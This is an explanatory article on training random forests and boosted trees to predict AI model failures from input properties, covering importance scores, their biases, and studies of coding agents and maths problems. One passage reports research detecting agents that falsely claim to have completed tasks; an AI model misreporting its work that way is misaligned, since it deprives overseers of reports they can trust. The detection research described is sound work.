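# Using random forests and boosted trees to find which input properties predict AI model failures

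## What does it mean to train trees on a model's failures?

Failure prediction with tree ensembles is a statistical method for finding which kinds of input an AI model gets wrong. Researchers run the model on many inputs, record each success and failure, and describe every input by measurable properties, such as its length or the number of reasoning steps it requires. They then train a second, much simpler model to predict the failures from those properties. This second model is usually a random forest or a set of boosted trees, both of which combine hundreds of small decision trees. Researchers then compute an importance score for each property from the trained model and read the scores as a ranking of which properties are most associated with failure.

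The *target model* is the AI system under study, for instance a large language model (LLM) or a coding agent. The *failure predictor* is the forest or boosted ensemble, which has access only to a table of properties and outcomes, not to the target model's internal computations. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, formalise this setup and call the failure predictor an "assessor". Write p for a prompt, f(p) for the list of numbers that describes it, and z for the target model's result, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. Training selects the predictor h that minimises the sum of ℓ(h(f(p)), z) over the training prompts, where the loss ℓ grows as the prediction moves away from the result. For a new prompt, h(f(p)) then estimates the chance of success without anyone running the target model.

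The importance scores are computed from the failure predictor h, so they describe how h uses the input properties. Explaining what happens inside the target model (a mechanistic explanation) requires experiments on the target model itself.

The practice comes from software engineering, where researchers trained trees on failures in code. Selby and Porter (1988), in *Learning from examples*, took 74 measurements of each of more than 4,700 modules from 16 NASA software systems and grew decision trees to identify the modules with high development effort or many faults. Across 9,600 trees grown under different settings, the average tree identified 79.3% of these modules. Selby and Porter (1989), in *Software metric classification trees help guide the maintenance of large-scale systems*, wanted developers to concentrate on the roughly 20% of a system that, by a common rule of thumb, causes 80%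 of its errors. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, introduced the ensemble method and an early importance score. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2004), in *Robust prediction of fault-proneness by random forests*, applied forests to five NASA data sets and found them generally more accurate than logistic regression.

### The workflow

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) applies the whole procedure to coding agents and cites the work on software defects as its reason for choosing tree ensembles. The study started from 45,769 programming tasks in 1,553 code repositories. In each task, an agent receives a description of a problem and must change the code so that the repository's tests pass. An agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted each task 4.8 times on average.

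Training the trees requires choosing how to label each outcome. Al-Haque and Johnson tried three labels: whether at least one attempt at a task succeeded (true of 67.5% of tasks), whether at least half did (61.7%), and the fraction that did. For a question-answering model, the label might be an exact match with the reference answer or a looser check that the output contains it. The ranking of properties depends on the label, because a property that predicts occasional failure may not predict total failure.

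Next comes the measurement of input properties. Al-Haque and Johnson computed 63, from the number of files in the repository to the number of pronouns per sentence in the task description, and dropped nine that largely duplicated others. The result is a table with one row per input. Three invented rows for a question-answering model might look like this:

| Prompt | Length in words | Reasoning steps | Contains a negation | Target model failed |
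|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train timetable question | 45 | 2 | no | no |
| Tax calculation | 180 | 6 | no | yes |
| Logic puzzle | 70 | 5 | yes | yes |

With three rows, the rules "longer than 60 words" and "more than four steps" fit the failures equally well. Telling them apart requires many more rows, including short prompts with many steps and long prompts with few.

The researchers then fit the ensemble on one part of the table and test it on another. Al-Haque and Johnson, for example, trained on 36,615 tasks and held out 9,154. If the ensemble has settings to tune, such as the depth of its trees, the researchers need separate data for tuning so that the held-out cases stay untouched until the final test. The importance scores come last, and they are worth interpreting only if the ensemble predicted the held-out cases well.

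### Trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no splits. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 300 failures. The algorithm tries every property and every cut-point, and keeps the split that leaves failures and successes least mixed within the two resulting groups. That split might be "more than four reasoning steps", with 150 failures among the 250 prompts above the cut (60%) and 150 among the 750 below it (20%). The algorithm then splits each group in the same way until a group contains a single outcome or is too small to divide. A new prompt's predicted risk is the failure rate of the final group, or leaf, that the splits place it in. Single trees are easy to read but unstable, because a few different training prompts can change the first split and every split below it.

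A random forest averages over many such trees. Breiman's procedure trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn at random with replacement from the training cases and is as large as the original set. Some cases appear several times in a given sample, and about a third are left out. At each split the algorithm considers only a small random group of properties, so one strong property cannot be the first split in every tree. The trees then vote, and the share of votes for failure serves as a risk score. Breiman proved that the forest's error cannot exceed ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s is the average margin by which the votes favour the right class and ρ is the average correlation between trees. The bound is loose, but it shows that the trees should be reasonably accurate individually and make their errors on different cases. On a set of sonar readings, individual trees misclassified 31.7%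 of cases and the forest misclassified 15.9%.

The cases missing from a tree's bootstrap sample are its *out-of-bag* cases, and they can be used to test the forest without holding out any data. For each case, the algorithm counts only the votes of trees that did not train on it. Breiman cites evidence that the resulting error estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set of the same size as the training set. This accuracy depends on the cases being independent. If the table contains ten runs of one task, a run can be out-of-bag for a tree while its near-duplicates are in the tree's sample, and the error estimate will be too low.

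Gradient boosting, which Friedman set out in *Greedy function approximation* (2001), grows its trees in sequence. In the widely used version from Chen and Guestrin's *XGBoost* (2016), the prediction is a sum over K trees, f₁(x) + … + f_K(x), and the algorithm builds each new tree to reduce the loss that remains after the earlier ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum is a log-odds, which converts directly into a probability. Shrinkage multiplies each new tree's output by a small factor, which limits the influence of any one tree and leaves room for later trees to improve the fit. Al-Haque and Johnson's boosted predictor had 400 trees and a shrinkage factor of 0.03.

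### Testing the predictor

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with half credit for ties. For example, among five held-out prompts, two failures might have risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three successes might have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The failure has the higher score in five of the six failure-success pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ordering gives 1, and a random ordering gives 0.5 on average.

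Accuracy would be misleading here. The agent solved 67.5% of Al-Haque and Johnson's tasks at least once, so a rule that always predicts success is right about two-thirds of the time. That rule's AUROC is exactly 0.5 because it gives every task the same score. The random forest and the boosted trees both reached an AUROC of 0.863 on the same held-out tasks.

Logistic regression reached 0.750 with the same 54 properties, and the difference shows why researchers accept the added complexity of trees. Logistic regression gives each property one weight, adds up the weighted values and turns the sum into a probability. If failures are rare up to four reasoning steps and common beyond that, it can only fit a gradual rise, whereas a tree can split at that point. If length raises the failure rate only in prompts that also contain a negation, a tree can split on negation first and then on length within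 that branch. With logistic regression, the analyst has to think of that combination and add it by hand. Trees also don't need properties to be rescaled, because a split depends only on the order of the values, so a repository's size in bytes can be used alongside a yes-or-no column. An analyst who already knew the right cut-points and combinations could probably close much of the gap, but the analysis is meant to find them.

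More flexible predictors than random forests are not always more accurate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) compared a random forest, which used 19 ratings of what each question demands, with a fine-tuned LLaMA language model, which used the full text of the question. The forest's AUROC averaged about 0.84 across 15 target models, on a par with the LLaMA model's. Training took 4 seconds per target model for the forest and 300 hours on one graphics processor for the LLaMA model. The forest's 19 inputs were also named properties that could be ranked. But a forest has no readable formula, and Breiman called it "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go" and offered importance scores as a first remedy.

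An ensemble produces those scores no matter how badly it predicts. A forest trained on shuffled labels will still split on some properties and rank one of them first. A ranking from a predictor with an AUROC near 0.5 therefore reflects chance. Al-Haque and Johnson got an AUROC of 0.599 using only their 27 properties of the task description, so a ranking of those properties alone would be weak evidence of which ones predict failure.

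How far an AUROC must be above 0.5 to be convincing depends on the amount of data and how many predictors the researchers tried. One check is to shuffle the labels many times and see how often the shuffled labels give an AUROC at least as high. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) used 10,000 shuffles to test whether the numbers stated in engineering problems were enough to tell flawed cases from valid ones. One random forest reached an AUROC of 0.72, which fewer than 1% of shuffles matched, but after correction for the study's twelve tests, the P value was 0.11.

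A forest can also reach a high AUROC without learning what causes failures. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) examined a forest that forecasts whether a "skill package", a bundle of extra material for an agent, will make the agent do worse on a task. The forest scored 0.878. A single yes-or-no column, whether the agent ever solved the task without the package, scored 0.829 on its own, because an agent with a success rate of zero cannot do worse. The forest's AUROC fell to 0.65 among the cases where the agent could do worse, and to 0.52 when the test set contained only new tasks. Fifteen of its 17 properties had the same values for every case from the same task, so the forest could use them to recognise a task from training and repeat its result.

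The remedy is to hold out whole groups of related cases. Al-Haque and Johnson held out whole tasks, which keeps repeated attempts at one task together. But their data average about 29 tasks per repository, so tasks with nearly the same repository measurements can appear in both the training and test sets. Some of the 0.863 may therefore reflect patterns specific to those repositories, and splitting by repository would show how much. Even with a clean split, a predictor may do worse on unfamiliar material. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that prediction weakened considerably on prompts from a different distribution than the training prompts.

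### Input properties and run properties

An *input property*, like everything in the table above, is fixed before the target model starts. A *run property* comes from the target model's output or actions, such as the length of its answer or the order in which an agent opens files. Run properties often look like strong predictors, but some decisions have to be made before they are known.

Input properties can help people decide whether to use the model at all, or instead send a prompt to a stronger model or give the task to a person. They can also guide further testing and help people decide whether to add more hard cases to a benchmark. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the target model answered each prompt five times. Boosted trees then ranked the prompts that had not yet failed by predicted risk, to help decide which to run again. Five answers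 without a failure are weak evidence that a prompt is safe, because a prompt that fails one time in ten will pass five times in a row 59% of the time.

Users can't measure some properties even though they are fixed in advance. Al-Haque and Johnson's patch properties, such as the number of separate edits, come from the reference solution, which is available to a benchmark designer but not to a developer with a new bug. Without these properties the AUROC drops only to 0.839, so someone with just the repository and the task description keeps most of the predictive power, although the doubt about familiar repositories still applies.

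Run properties are useful for decisions made during or after a run, such as whether to believe an agent that reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) trained boosted trees on agents' sequences of calls to simulated apps to detect false reports of success. The average AUROC was 0.856 on agents that were not in the training data. In a companion logistic regression, the clearest signs of a false report were frequent lookups, such as reading the mail outbox or listing payment cards.

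Stopping a run early to save compute is harder, because the predictor has to tell runs that will fail from runs of the same task that will succeed. An AUROC computed over all runs mostly compares runs of different tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) shows this with a score based only on how hard each task is. The score's AUROC was 0.945 over all runs but exactly 0.5 within a task, because every run of a task has the same score. Predictors that used the agent's actions so far reached 0.732 to 0.752 over all runs and only 0.498 to 0.542 within a task. They had mostly learned which tasks were hard, which input properties can show before the run begins.

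## How are the importance scores calculated, and why do they disagree?

Researchers calculate importance scores in at least five ways, and a property at the top of one ranking can be near the bottom of another. Much of the disagreement arises because the scores measure different things, and some comes from a known bias in one score, impurity importance.

A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose that 40 of 100 prompts fail and that the failure predictor is a tree with a single split, "more than three reasoning steps". Of the 60 prompts with three steps or fewer, 12 fail (20%). Of the 40 prompts with more, 28 fail (70%). The tree therefore gives every prompt a risk of 0.2 or 0.7, and it predicts failure when the risk exceeds one half. Assume that a held-out set of 100 prompts has the same counts. The number of steps then has these scores:

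| Score | Question | Value for "steps" |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | How well did splits on this property separate failures from successes in the training data? | 0.12 |
| Boosted-tree gain | How much did splits on this property reduce the training loss? | 12.5 |
| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does the finished predictor lose when this property's values become uninformative? | 0.24 |
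| Drop-column importance | How much worse is a new predictor that never had this property? | 0.16 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | How far does this property move a typical prediction? | 0.24 |

### Impurity importance and gain

Impurity importance is based on how mixed the outcomes are in a group of prompts. If a share p of the group fails, its *Gini impurity* is 2p(1 − p). This is the chance that two random draws from the group (with replacement) have different outcomes, so it is 0 when all outcomes match and 0.5 for an even mix. For all 100 prompts, the impurity is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. After the split, it is 0.32 among the 60 prompts with few steps and 0.42 among the 40 with many. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.36. The split therefore lowers the impurity by 0.12, which counts toward the importance of steps.

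In a larger tree, each split's credit also depends on how many prompts reach it. For a forest of T trees trained on n prompts, the impurity importance of property j is

(1/T) Σ (n_v/n) × [Gini(v) − (n_L/n_v) Gini(L) − (n_R/n_v) Gini(R)],

where the sum runs over every group v that any tree splits on property j, L and R are the two resulting groups, and n_v, n_L and n_R are the group sizes. Suppose the example tree goes on to split the 40 many-step prompts by whether they contain a negation, and that 17 of the 20 with a negation fail, against 11 of the 20 without. The impurity in this part of the tree falls from 0.42 to 0.375. Only 40% of prompts reach the split, so negation gets 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.018.

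Software often rescales the scores to add up to 1, which here would give 0.87 for steps and 0.13 for negation. The rescaled scores are easier to compare, but they don't show how much the properties explain together, since the scores of a useless forest also add up to 1.

The counterpart for boosted trees is *gain*, the reduction in training loss from all the splits on a property. Chen and Guestrin compare their split score to an impurity score, but derive it for a wider range of losses. Each training prompt has a slope g, which measures how fast its loss changes as the current prediction changes, and a curvature h, which measures how fast that slope itself changes. Write G and H for the sums of g and h within a group. The gain from a split is

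½ × [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ)] − γ.

The constant λ penalizes extreme predictions, and γ penalizes extra leaves. For a yes-or-no outcome under the usual logarithmic loss, g is the predicted risk p minus the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success), and h is p(1 − p).

If boosting starts every prompt at the average risk of 0.4, each failure has a slope of −0.6, each success has a slope of 0.4, and every curvature is 0.24. The 60 few-step prompts then have G = 12 and H = 14.4, while the 40 many-step prompts have G = −12 and H = 9.6. With both penalties at zero, the gain is ½ × (144/14.4 + 144/9.6) = 12.5.

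This number is a total over 100 prompts in units of loss, so it isn't comparable with the 0.12. A property's gain also accumulates over many trees, because shrinkage lets later trees repeat almost the same split. The total therefore favours a property that appears in hundreds of modest splits. Some software instead reports the average gain per split, which favours a property that appears in a few valuable ones, so anyone publishing a ranking should specify which measure they used.

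### Permutation and drop-column importance

Permutation importance measures how much a predictor's accuracy depends on one property. Researchers record the trained predictor's accuracy on held-out prompts, which were not used in training. They then shuffle that property's column in the table, so that each prompt gets another prompt's value, and run the same predictor again without retraining it. The importance is the original accuracy minus the accuracy after shuffling, averaged over several shuffles.

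The example tree correctly predicts 48 successes and 28 failures, for an accuracy of 0.76. After shuffling, its predictions have no relation to the outcomes. It still predicts success for 60% of prompts, and on average 60% of those succeed. It predicts failure for the other 40%, and on average 40% of those fail. Its expected accuracy is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the permutation importance is 0.76 − 0.52 = 0.24. The result varies between shuffles, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 for 100 prompts.

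In a random forest, the algorithm can instead shuffle a property's values among each tree's out-of-bag cases, record the change in the tree's error, and average that change over all trees. For numerical outcomes, Ramosaj and Pauly (2019) showed in *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models* that, under certain conditions, a property with no bearing on the outcome scores exactly zero on average, whatever the sample size, and an informative property's score approaches its true value as the data grow. The conditions include independent properties, trees that draw their training cases without replacement, and shuffles that move every case. Standard software does not guarantee the last condition, because an ordinary shuffle can leave some values in place.

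Permutation importance also depends on the measure of performance. In the larger example tree, the many-step prompts have a risk of 0.85 with a negation and 0.55 without one. Both exceed one half, so the tree predicts failure either way, and shuffling the negation column does not reduce accuracy. The column's permutation importance is therefore zero, even though its impurity importance is 0.018. Shuffling does reduce AUROC, from 0.775 to 0.75 on average, because the split helps rank prompts by risk. Accuracy is a poor choice when failures are rare, because many useful splits then separate risks that are both below one half.

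To calculate drop-column importance, researchers delete the property, train a new predictor on the remaining columns and compare its performance with the original's. In the single-split example, no columns remain to split on, so the new predictor always predicts success and is right 60% of the time. The importance is the drop in accuracy, 0.76 − 0.60 = 0.16. This is less than the permutation importance because the shuffled predictor still splits on the step counts, which are now wrong, and so does worse than a predictor trained without them. The gap depends on the performance measure. With AUROC, shuffling and deleting both reduce performance from 0.75 to 0.5, so both importances are 0.25.

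Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018), in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, regard drop-column importance as the ground truth, which researchers would always use if computing power were unlimited. It requires retraining the predictor once per property, or 54 times for Al-Haque and Johnson's table. But it measures only whether the predictor can do without the property. When two properties carry the same information, deleting either one barely affects the predictor's performance, however strongly both predict failure.

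### SHAP values

SHAP values divide one prediction among the input properties. The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives a fast method for applying this rule to random forests and boosted trees.

The calculation starts from the average prediction and reveals the prompt's properties one at a time. Each time, the expected prediction changes, and the newly revealed property gets the change as its contribution. The contribution can depend on which properties came earlier, so the SHAP value is the average over all possible orders. For property i among M properties, it is

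φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)].

S runs over every set of properties that excludes i, |S| is the number of properties in S, and f(S) is the expected prediction given only the values of those properties. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the properties in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With one property, there is only one order. The average prediction is 0.4, and revealing the number of steps changes it to 0.2 for few-step prompts and 0.7 for many-step prompts, so their SHAP values are −0.2 and +0.3. Adding a prompt's SHAP values to the average prediction always gives the prediction for that prompt. To get a global score, researchers ignore the signs and average the sizes, which gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24.

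This equals the permutation importance only because the two risks lie on opposite sides of 0.5. With risks of 0.1 and 0.4, the tree would predict success for every prompt, so shuffling would not reduce accuracy, but the mean absolute SHAP value would still be 0.144. The SHAP formula, unlike the one for permutation importance, also does not include the outcomes. If a forest has memorised noise in its training data, the noisy properties change its predictions and therefore have nonzero SHAP values, even though they do not help on new prompts.

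Direct calculation is impractical for tables with many properties, because 54 properties form about 18 quadrillion sets. TreeSHAP, the method of Lundberg and colleagues, finds f(S) by following the prompt down each tree. At a split on a property in S, it takes the branch that matches the prompt's value. At any other split, it takes both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. It can do this for all sets in a single pass by tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. The running time is proportional to T × L × D² for T trees with up to L leaves and depth D, so it no longer doubles with every added property. Explaining one prediction took 0.08 seconds for a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 properties.

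*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the software by how they fill in the unknown properties. The path-dependent version uses the training counts at each split, as just described. The interventional version substitutes values from a reference set of cases. The two versions can give different shares when properties are correlated. Shares for boosted trees are usually in log-odds, so their sizes can't be compared with those from a forest that outputs probabilities.

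Lundberg and colleagues' main argument for SHAP is *consistency*, the requirement that a property's score should not fall when a predictor changes to rely on that property more. They use two toy trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough to show that gain violates this requirement. In the first tree, the risk is 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second tree adds 10 points for any patient with a cough, so cough matters more than fever. If equal numbers of patients have each combination of symptoms, the average reduction in squared error from the cough split falls from 800 to 625, while fever gets 800, so gain ranks fever first. The mean absolute SHAP values are 25 for cough and 20 for fever, and permutation importance also correctly ranks cough first.

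This is because the second tree splits on cough first. When an outcome depends on two properties together, the later split often gets more of the credit, because the earlier split has already divided the data into groups that the later one can separate more cleanly. This happens even with perfect data, so collecting more prompts would not correct it.

A consistent method can still rank properties highest that don't matter. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which SHAP and TreeSHAP failed to identify the properties that generated the outcomes and gave misleading rankings.

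### The bias towards properties with many values

A more serious defect of impurity importance is that it is biased toward properties with many values, which have more chances to fit a random pattern and be chosen for a split. This matters for failure data because the number of values varies widely between properties. "Contains a negation" has two values and offers one possible split, while prompt length may have hundreds of values and offer hundreds of possible splits.

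*Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) demonstrated the effect by simulation. Each data set had 120 cases, a random yes-or-no outcome and five properties: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. None was related to the outcome, so a fair score would rate them equally. Over 1,000 data sets, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous property and those with many categories. Unordered categories are especially prone to this bias because the algorithm can divide them into two groups in so many ways. There is one way to divide two categories, but there are seven ways to divide four and more than half a million ways to divide 20.

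They then made the two-category property informative, with outcome rates of 30% and 70% for its two values, an effect as large as many that researchers hope to find in failure data. Impurity importance still failed to distinguish it from the four useless properties. Even among properties with the same number of values, the score favours those whose values are more evenly spread. For example, a yes-or-no column that is "yes" for half the prompts has an advantage over one that is "yes" for 2% of them.

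This problem is worse because the algorithm calculates impurity importance on the same cases it used to choose the splits, so a split that fits noise gets credit as if it had found a real pattern. Scornet (2020) proved in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that the scores in a tree add up to exactly the impurity that the tree removes. A tree grown until every leaf contains a single outcome removes all the impurity, including the part that is pure noise, so some property must get credit for that part.

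Suppose we add a random identifier to the 100-prompt example, with a different number for every prompt, and let the tree grow until its leaves are pure. If the tree splits first on "more than three steps", the impurity falls from 0.48 to 0.36. The tree cannot use that yes-or-no property again, so the remaining splits all divide the identifier into small ranges until every failure is separate from every success. The identifier's impurity importance is then 0.36, three times that of steps. But its splits don't help predict failures on new prompts, and shuffling it there doesn't change the accuracy on average. Because the tree has memorised noise, its accuracy on new prompts is about 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the first split alone, so the identifier's drop-column importance is about −0.12.

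Parr and colleagues found the same pattern in New York apartment listings. They trained a random forest to predict how much interest each listing would attract and added a column of random numbers. The random column had a higher impurity importance than the number of bedrooms or the number of bathrooms. It ranked last under both out-of-bag permutation importance and drop-column importance, and its drop-column importance was negative. Their forest kept at least five cases in each leaf, so modest limits on tree size do not remove the problem. Breiman and Adele Cutler had described the fast impurity score as "often very consistent with the permutation importance measure". Parr and colleagues stress the word "often" because impurity importance was the default in both widely used software packages they tested.

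The simplest remedy is permutation importance on held-out or out-of-bag cases. In the simulations of Strobl and colleagues, useless properties had an average score close to zero however many categories they had. But scores varied more between data sets for properties with many categories, so a useless one could still rank first by chance. The informative property ranked first in 93% of data sets when the outcome rates were 30% and 70%, but in only 19% when they were 45% and 55%, no better than picking one of the five properties at random. A different kind of forest, which chooses properties by a significance test and draws its training cases without replacement, raised these figures to 99% and 37%. With 120 cases, weak effects remained hard to find using any of these methods.

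Researchers can correct the bias of impurity importance while keeping its speed. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) give every property a shuffled copy, which has the same values but no relation to the outcome. At each split, the forest chooses among a random selection of originals and copies. A property's score is the total impurity reduction from the original minus the total from its copy. A useless property does as well as its copy on average, so its score is near zero. This calculation needs only one forest, whereas an earlier method that used shuffled copies added them to the table, doubling its width, and repeated the analysis up to 300 times.

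The corrected scores of useless properties are as likely to be negative as positive. Nembrini and colleagues use this to estimate how large a useless property's score could be by chance. They mirror the negative scores around zero and calculate P values from the resulting distribution. The method suits genetic data with thousands of mostly useless properties, but a table of 50 input properties might have only a handful of negative scores, too few for a precise P value.

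Liang and colleagues describe another correction, which includes out-of-bag cases when calculating impurity importance and fits the tree's splits with a penalty against overfitting. Scornet recommends never using the scores of fully grown trees. Adding a column of random numbers, as Parr and colleagues did, is an easy way to check any of these methods. A property that scores lower than the random column isn't worth interpreting. But the column should resemble the property it is compared with, because under impurity importance, random numbers with hundreds of values set too high a bar for a yes-or-no property.

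### When impurity importance has a clear meaning

Scornet was the first to show what quantity impurity importance estimates, and he did so for numerical outcomes under two main conditions. The properties must be independent of one another, and they must not interact, so each adds its own amount to the outcome regardless of the others. In symbols, Y = m₁(X₁) + … + m_d(X_d) + noise, where each function m_j depends only on property j. If the trees are deep but still have many cases in each leaf, the impurity importance of property j approaches the variance of m_j(X_j) as the data grow. The scores therefore divide the variation that the properties explain into one part for each property.

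The single-split example fits this description because it has only one property. The predicted risks of 0.2 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.06, and the outcomes have a variance of 0.24, so steps explains a quarter of the variation. Gini impurity is twice the variance for yes-or-no outcomes, so the impurity importance is 0.12 out of a total of 0.48. Permutation importance is also 0.12 if performance is measured by squared error, because shuffling raises the average squared error from 0.18 to 0.30. Scornet notes that under his conditions the two scores generally estimate the same quantity, up to a factor of two. In practice, therefore, they disagree because of finite data, the choice of performance measure, or properties that break the conditions.

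Even when the conditions hold, the scores are easy to misread as proportional to effect size. For a straight-line relationship, the score grows with the square of the slope, so if two properties have the same spread and one raises the outcome twice as fast, its importance is four times as high.

Scornet acknowledges that the theorem does not extend directly to yes-or-no outcomes, because the additive model has no equivalent for them. The fraction of attempts that succeeded is the closest of Al-Haque and Johnson's three labels to his setting. Input properties are also rarely independent. For example, longer prompts tend to require more steps.

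Scornet studies properties that interact, using an outcome that depends on their product. The properties have identical roles, so their scores should be equal. But two equally valid trees can divide the same total credit differently, depending on which property they split on first. As with fever and cough, the property in the later split gets more. Averaging over many trees that split in different orders can restore the balance, so a stable score requires an ensemble even where a single tree would predict well enough. Correlation between properties makes the division of credit ambiguous in a similar way. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) found that correlation also distorts permutation importance.

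### Properties that matter only together

The extreme case of an interaction is an exclusive-or, where the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose 100 prompts contain a question in English or French and ask for an answer in English or French, with 25 prompts for each combination. The target model fails exactly when the two languages differ. It therefore fails on half the English questions and half the French ones, and the same split holds for the language of the answer. Neither language alone helps predict failure, but the two together predict every outcome.

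A tree that splits first on the question's language leaves the impurity at 0.5, so the question's language scores zero. The next split, on the answer's language, reduces the impurity to zero, so the answer's language scores 0.5. A tree that splits in the opposite order reverses the scores. Over a forest, each language averages about 0.25, provided the trees find the pattern. The algorithm chooses each split by its immediate reduction in impurity, and a useless property with many values will usually offer a slightly larger first reduction by chance. Random selection of properties helps because it sometimes leaves one of the two languages as the best option. Researchers who remove every property that has no correlation with failure before training would delete both languages.

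Shuffling either language column reduces the predictor's accuracy from 1 to 0.5, so each language has a permutation importance of 0.5. Shuffling both together also reduces the accuracy to 0.5. The two individual scores add up to twice this joint loss because each includes the whole interaction. Drop-column importance is also 0.5 for each language. SHAP values instead divide the interaction equally between the languages. The average prediction is 0.5. Revealing the first language doesn't change it, and revealing the second changes it to 0 or 1. Averaged over the two orders, each language gets a SHAP value of 0.25 or −0.25.

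None of these numbers shows that the languages matter only as a pair, because two unrelated properties that each raised the risk on their own could have the same scores. Lundberg and colleagues address this with *SHAP interaction values*, which separate a property's own effect from the effects it shares with each other property. For two properties, the total interaction is the prediction with both known, minus the two predictions with only one known, plus the prediction with neither known. For a mismatched prompt this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. Each language gets half of this, which is its entire SHAP value, so its own effect is zero. A researcher with this result would know to test language mismatches and not French prompts in general. A simpler check is to shuffle both properties in a suspected pair together and compare the loss with the losses from shuffling each one separately, although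 54 properties form 1,431 pairs.

### From importance to direction

A high importance score for reasoning steps doesn't show whether more steps make failure more or less likely. If the two groups in the example swapped failure rates, giving many-step prompts a risk of 0.2 and few-step prompts a risk of 0.7, splitting on steps could improve the predictions just as much. Impurity importance and gain add up the improvements from splits, and the mean absolute SHAP value drops the signs on purpose. A negative permutation or drop-column score means that the predictor did better without the property's true values, usually because of noise. It doesn't mean that the property makes failure less likely.

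*Partial dependence* is the traditional way to recover the direction. Researchers set one property to the same value for every prompt, leave the other columns unchanged and average the predictions. They repeat this for a range of values and plot the results. In the single-split example, the curve is flat at 0.2 up to three steps and flat at 0.7 beyond that, which shows both the direction and the cut-off. The plot is useless for the two languages because the effects on matched and mismatched prompts cancel out. Setting every question to French gives an average risk of 0.5, and so does setting every question to English. If properties are correlated, the averages also include predictions for unrealistic prompts, such as ten-word questions with 12 reasoning steps.

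SHAP plots show each prompt separately. A *summary plot* has a row for each property, with one dot per prompt. A dot's horizontal position is its SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the property's value is high or low. If the high values are mostly on the right, the property raises the predicted risk. A *dependence plot* puts the property's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Prompts with the same property value but different SHAP values are a sign of an interaction. In the language example, French questions would appear at both +0.25 and −0.25, and colouring the dots by the answer's language would separate them.

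Lundberg and colleagues applied these plots to 20-year mortality among 9,932 people in a US health survey. Their boosted trees associated high systolic blood pressure with a greater risk of death, and the dependence plot showed that the increase was larger for younger people. The summary plot showed that blood pressure had little effect on the predictions for most people but a large effect on those for a minority with very high readings.

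That second pattern matters for AI failures because an average can hide a rare but severe trigger. Suppose a certain format occurs in 2% of prompts and raises the predicted risk by 50 percentage points. If it acts independently of the other properties, its mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.02. A property that occurs in half the prompts and raises the risk by only 5 points scores higher, at 0.025. A developer who read only the ranking would investigate the milder problem first. The summary plot would show the rare format as a few dots far to the right.

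## Which properties of a question predict that a language model will get it wrong?

Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 rank the properties associated with a language model's errors, and each ranks a different one first: the number of noun phrases in a maths problem, the match between a reference solution and a student's work, the share of noun compounds in an instruction, and how much a question depends on recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' lists of properties, which barely overlap. The studies also differ in how strictly they tested their predictors, and only one used benchmarks that were absent from the training data.

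### Maths word problems

*What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?* (Srivatsa and Kochmar, 2024) tested four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. The models were Llama2-13B, Llama2-70B, Mistral-7B and MetaMath-13B, all from 2023 and far weaker than current ones. Each model attempted every problem five times. The average success rate on the test problems ranged from 36% for Mistral-7B to 64% for MetaMath-13B.

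For each model, Srivatsa and Kochmar kept only the problems that the model solved in all five attempts or in none. This removes about half of the test problems and leaves the clearest cases, so the task is easier than predicting the result on an arbitrary problem. The labels are still somewhat noisy, because a model with an 80% chance of solving a problem will solve it in all five attempts about a third of the time.

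The 23 properties fall into three groups. Linguistic properties describe the question's length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Mathematical properties include the number and variety of operations in the reference solution. The third group covers outside knowledge, such as the number of cents in a dollar. The properties that come from the reference solution are unavailable for a new problem, just as patch properties are for a new coding task.

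Srivatsa and Kochmar trained a logistic regression, a decision tree and a random forest for each target model. The forest was the most accurate of the three for every model, but its lead over a constant guess was often small:

| Target model | Test problems | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome | Accuracy of the random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 668 | 71.9% | 76.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 711 | 60.1% | 71.7% |
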